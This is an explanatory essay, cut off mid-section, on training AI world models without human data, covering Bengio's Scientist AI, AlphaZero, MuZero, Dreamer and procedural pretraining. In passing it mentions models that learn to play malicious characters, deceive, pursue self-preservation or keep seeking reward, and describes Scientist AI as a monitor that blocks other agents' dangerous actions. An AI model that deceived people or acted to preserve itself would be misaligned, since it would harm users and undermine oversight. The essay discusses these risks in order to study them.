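# Training an AI to model the world without human-generated data

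## What does it mean to train an AI without human data, and why would anyone want to?

Human-free training means training an AI system on data that no person produced. It excludes text, code and images made by people, human demonstrations of tasks, and human ratings of the system's performance. Few prominent systems come close to this. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude learned mostly from enormous amounts of human writing, and their developers then refined them with more examples and judgements from people.

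Two groups are interested in training AI without human data, and their aims differ. Some researchers think that human knowledge limits what a machine can learn. Others worry about what a machine picks up, besides knowledge, when it learns by imitating people. Much of the discussion in the second group concerns Scientist AI, a design by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues for a system that estimates what is true and has no goals of its own.

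### World models, and how machines come by them

A *world model* is a learned system that predicts what happens in the world, or in some part of it, from what it has observed or done. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes such models as accounts of how the world evolves and how actions influence what comes next. Given the present state s and an action a, the model supplies P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each possible next state s′. It can forecast many steps ahead by taking its own predictions as input. People do something similar. In the tutorial's example, an observer who sees an act performed above water recognizes at once that it would end in catastrophe if the water were not there, even if the observer has never seen that happen.

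How much a system must do to count as a world model is still an open question, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). In the design that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the world model generates theories of cause and effect that would explain the observations, and a separate "inference machine" uses those theories to assign probabilities to answers to questions.

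Today's language models get whatever world model they have mainly from text. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, a program cuts a huge collection of writing into short pieces (words or parts of words) and shows the model a passage with the continuation hidden. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The program then gives the model a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it assigned to the actual next piece. The penalty is about 0.7 if q is one half and about 4.6 if q is one in a hundred. The program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of pieces of text.

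On average, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers actually continue a text in each way. Matching those frequencies takes a good deal of knowledge about the world, because what people write depends on what is true. For example, knowing that glass breaks helps a model finish a sentence about a dropped wine glass. But the score doesn't depend on whether the text itself is true. Bengio and Cohen's paper gives the example "AI will never surpass humans". Learning to predict that sentence well teaches a model about writers, but not whether the claim is right. The score also doesn't depend on whether the writer's intentions are good, so a model that predicts well will continue a ransom note as a blackmailer would.

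*Reinforcement learning* works by trial and error. The system takes an action, its surroundings respond, and a number called the reward records how well things went. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In *self-play*, a form of reinforcement learning that suits games, the system practises against copies of itself. The system's actions determine what it observes next, so it can in effect run experiments, whereas a pretrained model's guesses have no effect on the text it sees next. Reward also gives the system a goal. Bengio points out in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that such a system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming after training has ended.

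Developers now use both methods to train most leading models. They pretrain a model on text, then use reinforcement learning in a stage called *post-training* to improve its reasoning, tool use and manners towards users. Because both methods shape the finished model, it is hard to tell whether a given bad behaviour came from imitation or reward-seeking.

Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to learn by weighing explanations against evidence, in the way that Bayes' rule prescribes. Before looking at any data D, one gives each hypothesis h a probability P(h), its *prior*. Afterwards the hypothesis has a new probability, its *posterior*:

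P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

Here P(D | h) is the probability of seeing those data if the hypothesis were true, and dividing by P(D) makes the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to one. Suppose one coin in a hundred is a trick coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and the rest are fair. If a coin picked at random lands heads five times in a row, the posterior probability that it is a trick coin rises from 1% to about 16%. After ten heads in a row, it is about 78%. The result also depends on the prior, so someone who began by thinking trick coins were common would have been convinced sooner.

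In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a neural network until its answers come close to Pₙ, the posterior reached by updating a prior P₀ on n pieces of data. They call the network "honest" if its answers depend on the prior, the class of model and the data, and not on what those answers might bring about. An honest network can still be wrong if the prior is poor, the data are thin or there is too little computing power.

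### The dilemma

Scientist AI is intended to help human scientists, to check the actions that other AI systems propose and block the dangerous ones, and to help researchers build more capable systems safely. Its designers want it to explain human behaviour without imitating it, because people are agents with their own goals and are not reliably honest or benign. On this view, a model that learns to continue human writing also learns to continue the writing of liars and bullies. Bengio adds that self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are pervasive themes in human writing.

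One critic of the plan argued that such a system would be hard to train without human data, but that pretraining it on human data would produce yet another AI that can play a malicious character. A *character*, which researchers also call a "persona", is a consistent speaker or agent that a language model can imitate. A malicious character deceives people, harms them or seeks power against their wishes.

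The critic made the point in a single sentence without evidence, and both halves are weaker than they sound. "Hard" doesn't specify how hard, or for what. Being able to play a malicious character also doesn't mean playing one unprompted, just as a novelist can write a convincing poisoner without being one. Scientist AI would need some understanding of villains too, since Bengio and colleagues (2026) expect an honest predictor to model the planning and deception of others. They deny that predicting a liar requires lying, and much of the dispute is about whether a trained network can do the first without the second.

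Bengio also proposes to train on human data. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interview podcast, that training would use the same kind of data as today's advanced models, with modifications. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the nonprofit where he leads the research, describes a system that learns from human text by trying to explain it. The plan therefore depends on a system being able to learn from human data without acquiring a malicious character.

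People who want to train AI without human data mostly want to make it more capable. The best known are David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning predominantly from their own experience. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge one can extract from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*).

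Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to act on this. Huang and Lin, who are investors in the company, describe its ambition in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. Other investors evidently share that ambition, since Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, puts the company's value at $5 billion.

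This second motive is in tension with the first. Silver's approach relies on reinforcement learning, and Bengio and Cohen's paper describes the pursuit of reward, like imitation, as a source of dangerous goals in its own right. A system trained without any human data could therefore still be the kind Bengio is trying to avoid.

### Four grades of "without human data"

People who talk about training without human data often mean different things by it. It helps to separate four grades, each stricter than the one before:

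- (a) no demonstrations or ratings;
- (b) no text, code or images that people made;
- (c) no observations in which people or their works appear;
- (d) no simulator, reward or architecture that people wrote.

Silver and Sutton distinguish the mass of human-generated data used in current practice from the expert examples and preferences that developers add later. Grade (a) drops only the later additions. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in 2025 with R1-Zero. It took a language model already pretrained on human text and improved it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, using no expert solutions or human raters in that stage. The pretraining text included web pages with plenty of worked solutions, so the model trained without demonstrations only in the last stage.

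An example of grade (b) is a model that learns to predict the next frame of video from a camera left running above a street for years. Nobody composed the footage to show or say anything, and the training data includes no books. Text generated by a language model would not qualify, because that model learned from human data and its output reflects what it learned.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, is the familiar example of grade (c). It learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play, without training on any games played by people. People invented these games, but their contribution reached AlphaZero through the program that enforced the rules and determined the winner, not through any record of what people do.

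That program is what grade (d) would forbid, and no system can meet grade (d), because somebody has to write the learning procedure, choose the sensors and decide what counts as an error or a success. Developers can let a computer search for a better network design, but people still define the set of possible designs and choose the score used to rank them. Ineffable's system, whatever form it takes, will also start from choices like these.

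Bayes' rule also leads to this result, because a posterior requires a prior. The 2025 Scientist AI paper favours simple theories by making a theory's prior fall exponentially with the number of bits needed to state it. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the weight. But the number of bits depends on the language used to state the theory, and somebody has to choose that language. A prior can also include far more than a preference for simplicity. *AI and World Models* (2026) suggests that a model of the physical world could begin with strong prior probability on the known laws of physics, which would give it the results of several centuries of human work without any training data.

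This last kind of help looks harmless from a safety standpoint, since the equations of mechanics contain no speakers or schemes. The dilemma depends on whether the human contribution includes characters that a model could learn to play, and grades (a) to (c) differ a good deal in this respect. Ranking proposals simply by how little people contributed would therefore be a mistake.

Dropping demonstrations and ratings removes almost none of the characters a model can learn from human data. R1-Zero began from the same sort of text as any other language model, including all the villains in it. Dropping human-made text, code and images removes the main source of characters, which is the written record in which people state their aims, argue for them and conceal them. People still appear in recordings, however. A street camera records pickpockets, and a model that predicts the next frame well will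 learn to anticipate the hand going into the bag. It is doubtful that this amounts to learning a character, since the model has learned how a thief moves but has no first-person account of wanting the purse. But if the camera has a microphone, the recordings will also include people lying to one another, and shop signs and newspapers will appear in the footage. Only grade (c) removes all of this material, and a developer who goes that far also discards the evidence from which a model might learn what people are like.

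### A game board and everything else

AlphaZero learned a model of one domain, while the dilemma concerns a model of the world at large. A chessboard has 64 squares, the rules of chess are exact and complete, and a program can play millions of games without interacting with anything outside the computer. Most of the successes without human data have some of these advantages.

How much of the world a model must cover depends on what it is for. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) confines its definition to the physical world. *AI and World Models* observes that Bengio has not defined the scope of his world model, which may include the human social and mental world. His second intended use, checking an AI agent's actions, suggests that it must. Suppose a company's AI agent proposes to email the payroll department new bank details for an employee. Whether that is harmful depends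 on who asked for the change, what the clerk who reads the email will believe, and what the clerk will do about it. A system that checks the agent's actions therefore has to predict people, which a model of physics alone could not do.

Even some of the strongest advocates of learning from experience doubt that anyone could simulate such a world on a computer. In an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed defend what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so approximations of it need continual updating. If they are right, a program's mastery of chess without seeing a human game is weak evidence that a machine could learn, also without human data, to predict what the payroll clerk will do.

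## How far does trial and error in a simulator get?

The best evidence that a machine can reach superhuman ability without human data comes from games. AlphaZero and related systems learned in a *simulator*, a program that stands in for the world during training. The simulator takes the system's action and returns the resulting situation, along with any reward.

### Go without human games

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned from games between people, then improved by self-play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor that learned from self-play alone.

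The program AlphaGo Zero started with a neural network with random weights, so its first games were random too. It improved by repeating a loop of search, play and training. The network takes a board position and outputs a list p of probabilities for the possible moves and a value v, an estimate of who will win. The value runs from −1 (the player to move will lose) to +1 (that player will win).

Before each move, the program searches through 1,600 possible continuations of the game. At every point in a continuation it follows the move with the highest total of

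Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the positions the move has led to, P is the probability the network initially gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. U is a bonus for promising moves that the search has rarely tried. Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1. A move with a Q of 0.5 and a P of 0.4 that the search has tried 99 times gets a total of 0.504. A move with a Q of 0.4 and a P of 0.3 that it has tried only once gets 0.55, so the search tries that one next. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result enters the averages of all the moves that led there.

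The search then produces a new list of move probabilities, π, in which the moves it tried most often rank highest. These are usually much better than the network's first guesses, because the search has looked ahead. The program picks a move from π, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

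plus a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. Here z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The squared term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting winners, and the sum shrinks as its first guesses come closer to the results of the search. The sum has the same form as the penalty that trains a language model to predict text, except that the program's own search supplies the target instead of a human writer.

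The rules determine who won each game, and that outcome corrects the errors in v. Without it, a program that learned only from its own estimates might never improve. A better network guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from, as Silver and Hassabis explain in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), DeepMind's announcement of the program.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games, and it beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. Master used human data and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, and came to prefer some previously unknown variants. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that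 human players learn early.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. The network trained on human games was still better at predicting which moves people would make and which professional would win.

### The same loop for chess and shogi

AlphaZero applied almost the same procedure to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate copy for each game, then tested the copies in 100-game matches against leading programs.

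| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Opponent | Won, drawn, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60, 0, 40 |

The training times make this look easier than it was. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. In chess, the system played nearly 1,400 games a second. A person playing one-hour games day and night would need about 5,000 years to play as many chess games as the system did in training.

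AlphaZero independently discovered all 12 of the most common human chess openings, which shows that people and machines can reach the same knowledge by different routes when they face the same problem. But AlphaZero knew the rules perfectly and relied on them at every step of its search.

### Learning the rules as well

When AlphaZero considers a move, the simulator supplies the position that would follow, the legal moves in that position, and whether the game would be over. Nobody can write out such rules for a kitchen or an office. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give this as the reason that such planners don't carry over directly to robotics, industrial control or intelligent assistants. Their program, MuZero, searches with a model that it has learned. The model has three parts:

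- s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
- rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
- pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the observations so far, such as recent screens of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The function f takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, the same outputs as AlphaZero's network. MuZero can look several moves ahead by applying g repeatedly, without running the game.

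DeepMind trained the model on stretches of actual play, feeding it the same actions for five steps. Training adjusted all three functions to bring the predicted rewards closer to the rewards the program had received, the predicted values closer to the later results, and the predicted move probabilities closer to the choices of the search. The procedure doesn't require the hidden state to describe the board or the screen.

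MuZero's model deliberately doesn't predict full images. In a racing game with clouds drifting overhead, a model that had to predict every pixel would use much of its capacity on the clouds, and searching through complete images would take too much computing. MuZero's model can ignore the clouds because they don't affect the score. Training the model on the same quantities that the search uses also concentrates its accuracy where it helps the search.

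MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect simulator, even when the search ran for ten seconds a move instead of the tenth of a second used in training. In the Atari games, longer searches soon stopped helping, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed to the model being less accurate there.

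MuZero learned without the rules only in a limited sense, because a simulator still ran the games, listed the legal moves in each position the program actually faced, and kept score. MuZero's model was also deterministic, so it predicted a single outcome for each action, and the method didn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. These limits matter for office work, which involves a lot of chance and hidden information.

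A model that keeps only what affects one score is also a poor basis for a general world model. Scientist AI would have to answer questions that nobody had thought of during its training, and some would be about details that such a model leaves out.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

The Dreamer programs, by contrast, learn to reproduce the images they receive. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, whose world model compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code from the action taken. The model is also trained to redraw each image from its code. An "actor" network that chooses actions and a "critic" network that estimates future reward then practise on sequences of about 15 steps predicted by the world model.

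Hafner and colleagues tested which learning signals mattered on 14 tasks and found that performance depended mostly on reconstructing the observations, and much less on using rewards to shape the model. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a world model without goals, although the actor still needed rewards to turn the model's predictions into behaviour.

Their best-known test was Minecraft, a video game set in a randomly generated world of blocks. To get a diamond, a player must gather wood, make tools, dig for iron, smelt it, and find a diamond deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. Earlier programs had needed recordings of human play or a hand-designed sequence of lessons.

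DreamerV3 had neither, and all ten of its training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. At 20 steps a second, that is about 58 days of play, although Hafner and colleagues report about 100 days. By the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes.

The designers also helped the program by rewarding it for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond, which is close to giving it a recipe. They let it craft items with a single command and made blocks easier to break. This help contains a lot of human knowledge about how to find a diamond, though none of it is human data in the sense of grades (a) to (c).

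Two years later, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tried the reverse arrangement in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft recorded by paid players, without interacting with the game during training. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards. Finally, it improved by reinforcement learning inside its own world model.

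| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of human play | none | 2,541 hours |
| Practice in the game | 100 million steps | none |
| Controls | simplified commands | raw mouse and keyboard |
| Length of an episode | up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Hardware | one graphics processor for about 9 days | 256 to 1,024 TPUs |

The two diamond rates are not comparable, because Dreamer 4 had harder controls and twice as long to play. Its 0.7% rate is also only seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes, so a few lucky finds would change it noticeably. It reached the earlier stages more reliably, making a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron one in 29%.

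Dreamer 4 needed recorded actions for only part of its training. When Hafner and colleagues gave it all the video but only 100 hours of the matching mouse and keyboard actions, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as with the full set, by two measures of image quality. The model learned mostly from the video. The researchers suggest that future models could learn in this way from videos on the web. Such a model might not need text, but the videos would still be human-generated data.

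### "Zero data" that starts from human text

Some methods for language models also claim to use no data. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system, Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model sets problems for itself and solves them. The model writes short computer programs and inputs for them. A separate program runs each one, rejects those that are faulty or unsafe or that give different results from one run to the next, and records the output. The model can then practise three kinds of reasoning:

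- deduction, in which it predicts the output from the program and the input;
- abduction, in which it finds an input that would produce a given output;
- induction, in which it reconstructs the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

No person supplies the problems or the solutions, but the published algorithm requires a "Pretrained base LLM" (large language model). This is grade (a) of the four grades, like DeepSeek's R1-Zero. "Zero data" describes the last stage of training, after the model has learned from human writing and code.

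The method starts from a pretrained model because a language model with random weights would almost never receive a reward. In Go, even random moves bring a game to an end and produce a winner, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first games. An untrained language model would print random characters. With 100 characters to choose from, the chance of producing one particular 30-character program is one in 10⁶⁰. Many programs of that length are valid, but gibberish vastly outnumbers them. Pretraining on procedural data, which simple programs generate without human text, might also get the model to the point where trial and error can begin, but that would still be pretraining rather than self-play.

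### The bet on experience

Silver and Sutton's "The Era of Experience" (2025) extends the lesson of these games to intelligence in general. Silver and colleagues had already made part of this argument in the AlphaGo Zero paper, writing that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and may limit what a system can achieve. The match against the network trained on human moves is good evidence of such a limit in Go.

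In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton also argue that experience will eventually far outgrow the supply of human data, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Their agents would use world models to predict the consequences of actions, and would keep adapting to their surroundings for months or years instead of finishing their training before release. The argument has some force, because a fixed body of human writing doesn't improve with the learner the way AlphaGo Zero's opponent did when it played against itself, always at exactly its own strength.

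Kahn reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to pursue the idea, in Europe's largest ever seed round (a company's first major funding). In September it confirmed six more "cofounders". Three had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II.

In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, described the company at the time as having "grand ambitions and no product". The money, hires and chips show that people trust Silver's remarkable record, but they aren't evidence that his method works outside games.

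Sutton and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, which also wants agents to learn from their own experience "rather than from us", as Sequoia Capital puts it in introducing an interview with them. They want to build a system with a trillion adjustable numbers that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a training method.

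These are ambitions stated on an investment firm's podcast, and they need experiments to support them. Sutton's confidence deserves some weight because he was right to keep working on reinforcement learning when few others believed in it, but that doesn't establish that a trillion-parameter mind can run on 20 watts.

### Leaving the game

Games provide exact rules, easy repetition and a clear score. Research since AlphaZero has reduced the need for each of these but has not eliminated it.

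MuZero and DreamerV3 learned models of their games, but they could correct their mistakes by playing the real game. Dreamer 4 did not play the real game during reinforcement learning, so any errors in its model could lead it to learn the wrong behaviour. Hafner and colleagues tested several learned models of Minecraft by having a human player attempt 16 tasks inside each. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model but only 5 in the larger version of a rival, Oasis. When the player put down a few blocks in Oasis, the model soon filled the scene with large structures that nobody had built. An agent rewarded for building walls there could learn to place three blocks and wait, which would be useless in the real Minecraft. Dreamer 4's own model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

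Running many trials is even harder outside a computer. If each real-world trial took a day, 44 million trials, the number of chess games AlphaZero played, would take about 120,000 years, or 24 years with 5,000 robots working in parallel. This comparison is somewhat unfair because newer methods learn more from each trial. A version of MuZero that went back over its old games needed only 200 million frames of play per Atari game, about 39 days' worth, to reach a median score more than seven times the human level. But real-world mistakes can do harm, unlike mistakes in Atari. Hafner and colleagues chose recordings for Dreamer 4 partly because a half-trained robot is often unsafe to run, and someone has to tidy up after each attempt.

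The lack of a clear score would hinder Silver's larger ambition most. The rules of Go determine who wins, and DreamerV3's designers could list 12 milestones because people already knew how to find diamonds. Nobody can write such a list for the discovery of all knowledge, which is Ineffable's goal. Silver and Hassabis were more cautious in 2017, when they hoped that similar techniques would help with "other structured problems", such as protein folding. DeepMind later made great progress on protein folding, but its program AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had measured in laboratories, not through self-play.

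Prediction has a built-in score because a forecast either comes true or doesn't. A system that only predicts therefore needs no list of milestones and avoids some of the dangers of training on rewards. But somebody still has to decide what it should observe, and a score that counts every pixel equally doesn't reflect that a clerk's face matters more than the wallpaper behind it.

Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis would apply even to a much better simulator. Any simulator runs on a computer that is a tiny part of the world, and the world also contains people and other machines, many as complicated as the agent trying to predict them. So every model must leave things out, and some of those things will matter. Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake".

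If they are right, an agent can't finish learning about the world in a simulator. This would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to scale up AlphaZero's method by replacing the chessboard with a richer simulator. Simulators would still be useful, though. Pilots can learn to land in flight simulators that leave out almost everything in the world because the designers know which parts matter for landing. MuZero worked for a similar reason, since the score determined what mattered. But nobody can tell in advance what is safe to leave out of a system that should be able to check any action an AI agent might propose.

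Silver could accept much of this. The agents in "The Era of Experience" keep learning throughout their lives, so they could start in a simulator and continue in the world. But if they continue among people, they will learn from human-generated data. An agent that learned payroll work on the job would read the clerk's emails, and every reply would be human-generated text that shaped what the agent did next. It would soon fail grade (b) as well as grade (c), even if its developers had never given it any human-written text.

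An agent that stayed in the simulator would avoid this, but it would be worse at predicting people, as AlphaGo Zero already showed on a small scale. Self-play can teach a system to predict people when they do what works best, as Go professionals often do. It helps much less in predicting a clerk who approves the new bank details because it is late on Friday and the email seemed to come from the boss.

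## Can data with no human author teach general prediction?

Self-play teaches a system to win a particular game. To teach something more general, some researchers have used simple programs to generate endless sequences of symbols, without human text or a language model, and trained a network only to predict what comes next. This *procedural data* contains no speakers, and therefore no examples of people lying or bullying. If skill at prediction carries over from one subject to another, a network could acquire much of it this way and need less human writing afterwards.

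### The ideal predictor

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described how a machine with unlimited computing power could predict any sequence that a program can generate. The machine considers every possible program, discards those whose output disagrees with the data so far, and averages the predictions of the rest, giving more weight to shorter programs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, state the rule as

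M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

Here x is the sequence so far and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. A computer that took its program from coin flips would run a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M(x) is the probability that its output would begin with x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

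Suppose only two programs fit the data, one 10 bits long and the other 20. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−20), so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the shorter one. If the shorter program prints 1 next and the longer one prints 0, the machine gives 1 a probability of about 99.9%. If the next bit is 0, the shorter program no longer fits the data, and the longer one has all the weight. This is Bayes' rule with much the same prior that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI.

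The method has a remarkable guarantee. Suppose a program of N bits generates the data, and the machine always guesses the likelier bit. All the weights together add up to at most one. Whenever the machine guesses wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were wrong too, and they drop out. After k mistakes, at most 2^(−k) of the weight is left. But the true program never drops out, and its weight is 2^(−N), so k can't exceed N. If a million-bit program generated an endless film, the machine would make at most a million mistakes, however long it watched. (Some of the programs in the sum could describe agents with aims of their own, which is a safety problem even for this ideal predictor.)

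Nobody can build the machine, because the sum includes infinitely many programs and some of them run forever without printing another symbol. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never finish, so a computer working through the sum can't always tell whether a silent program will ever print something that fits.

Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the sum computable but removes the guarantee. For any predictor that a computer can run, someone can write a slightly longer program that runs the predictor on the sequence so far and then prints the bit that the predictor rated less likely. The predictor will be wrong about every bit of that sequence. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical chapter on the approach, traces this kind of conflict to the philosopher Hilary Putnam and concludes that there is no universal learning method.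 *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Tom Sterkenburg's related finding that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal predictor's optimality properties.

Ordinary data doesn't come from a program written to defeat the predictor, so it also matters how badly an approximation does on less contrived data. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a trained network whose total penalty for its predictions exceeds the ideal predictor's by η bits on average. It proves that the network's extra error is also only about η when averaged over all environments, weighted by their prior probability. In a single environment with prior probability w, however, the extra error can be as large as about η/w. If η is 0.01 and the environment takes 20 bits to describe, that is roughly 10,000, enough for thousands of worthless predictions.

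The two results are compatible because a network can predict badly after an opening sequence that hardly any program produces. These errors barely raise its average error, but in the one environment that begins with that sequence, the network makes them every time. Our world is a single environment, and it surely takes far more than 20 bits to describe, so a network could score well on random programs and still predict our world poorly. Li and Teng's theory supports adding training data from rare but important environments, which requires someone to know which ones those are.

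### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks to approximate the ideal predictor. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. The network then learned to predict each symbol from the ones before it, with the same penalty used to train language models. Training took 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences each. Because the programs kept changing, the network could predict well only by inferring from the first symbols what sort of program had produced them. In theory, a network that reached the lowest possible penalty would make the same predictions as a Bayesian average over all the programs.

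Larger networks predicted the output of new random programs better. Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested the networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, did somewhat better than chance, but the researchers describe the gain in accuracy as small. They also note that human text has an advantage because books and conversations are full of what people want a model to know, while a random program could in principle print a picture of a cow or the works of Shakespeare but almost never will.

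Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, tested the idea on real text. He explains why random programs help by noting that a monkey at a typewriter has to hit every letter of Shakespeare by luck, while a monkey at a computer only has to type a program that prints Shakespeare, which is much shorter than the text because English has so much structure. Computation therefore turns noise into data with patterns. Bloem passed random characters through neural networks with random weights, then passed some of the outputs through more random networks to add structure. He trained transformers on about 20 million of these sequences.

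Without any further training, Bloem's transformers predicted characters from Wikipedia, a German book and computer code. Guessing evenly among the 256 possible characters would give a penalty of 8 bits per character, and all the models did better than that. On these real sources they also beat a simple statistical method that counts which characters have followed which in the same passage, and larger models did better still. But on most of the artificial test sequences, they did worse than the simple method. They didn't master even a pattern as easy as six random bits followed by the same six in reverse. Bloem calls the word "universal" a slight overstatement.

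He then trained one of the models further on Wikipedia and on the code of the Linux operating system. It reached about the same final score as a model that started from random weights, but got there about a million sequences sooner. It had already trained on 20 million artificial sequences, so the method saves computing only if many later models start from the same pretrained model.

Most random programs print something dull, so in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to find the useful ones. A generator network writes programs, a computer runs them, and a learner network practises predicting the output. Both networks start from random weights, whereas Absolute Zero Reasoner started from a model trained on human text. The generator earns a high reward when learning from the output would move the learner's weights in the direction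 they have been moving over the second half of training so far. A reward for output that was hard to predict wouldn't have worked, because the generator could have earned it by printing noise. Noise pushes the weights in no consistent direction, and output the learner has already mastered hardly moves them, so the generator gets little reward for either.

The generator produced a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while random sampling would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average. The learner became able to learn some new tasks from examples in its input. For instance, it reversed strings almost perfectly after enough examples.

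Its predictions of text, images, speech and music also improved steadily with more self-play, although it had trained on none of these. Cowsik and colleagues fitted the results with the formula

L = E + A × C^(−b),

where L is the penalty, C is the amount of computing, and E is a floor that no amount of extra computing will get below. For web text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removed about a quarter of the penalty above the floor, and halving it would take about 280 times as much. Models trained directly on text improve at broadly similar rates, but their floor can be lower because they also learn facts from the text.

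This is the best evidence so far that a model can get better at predicting natural data without training on any. But the models had fewer than 25 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while leading language models have many billions. The researchers also used scores on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so a little information about real data influenced the training. Self-play did worse on text and code than training on sentences from human-designed artificial grammars, although it did much better on images, music and speech.

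### Procedural data first, human text afterwards

The experiments with larger models use procedural data only as a warm-up. In an early version, described in *Injecting structural hints* (2023), a model about the size of GPT-2 trained on an artificial language with a single kind of structure, and then on English, Japanese or Basque, to test which kinds of structure make a human language easier to learn.

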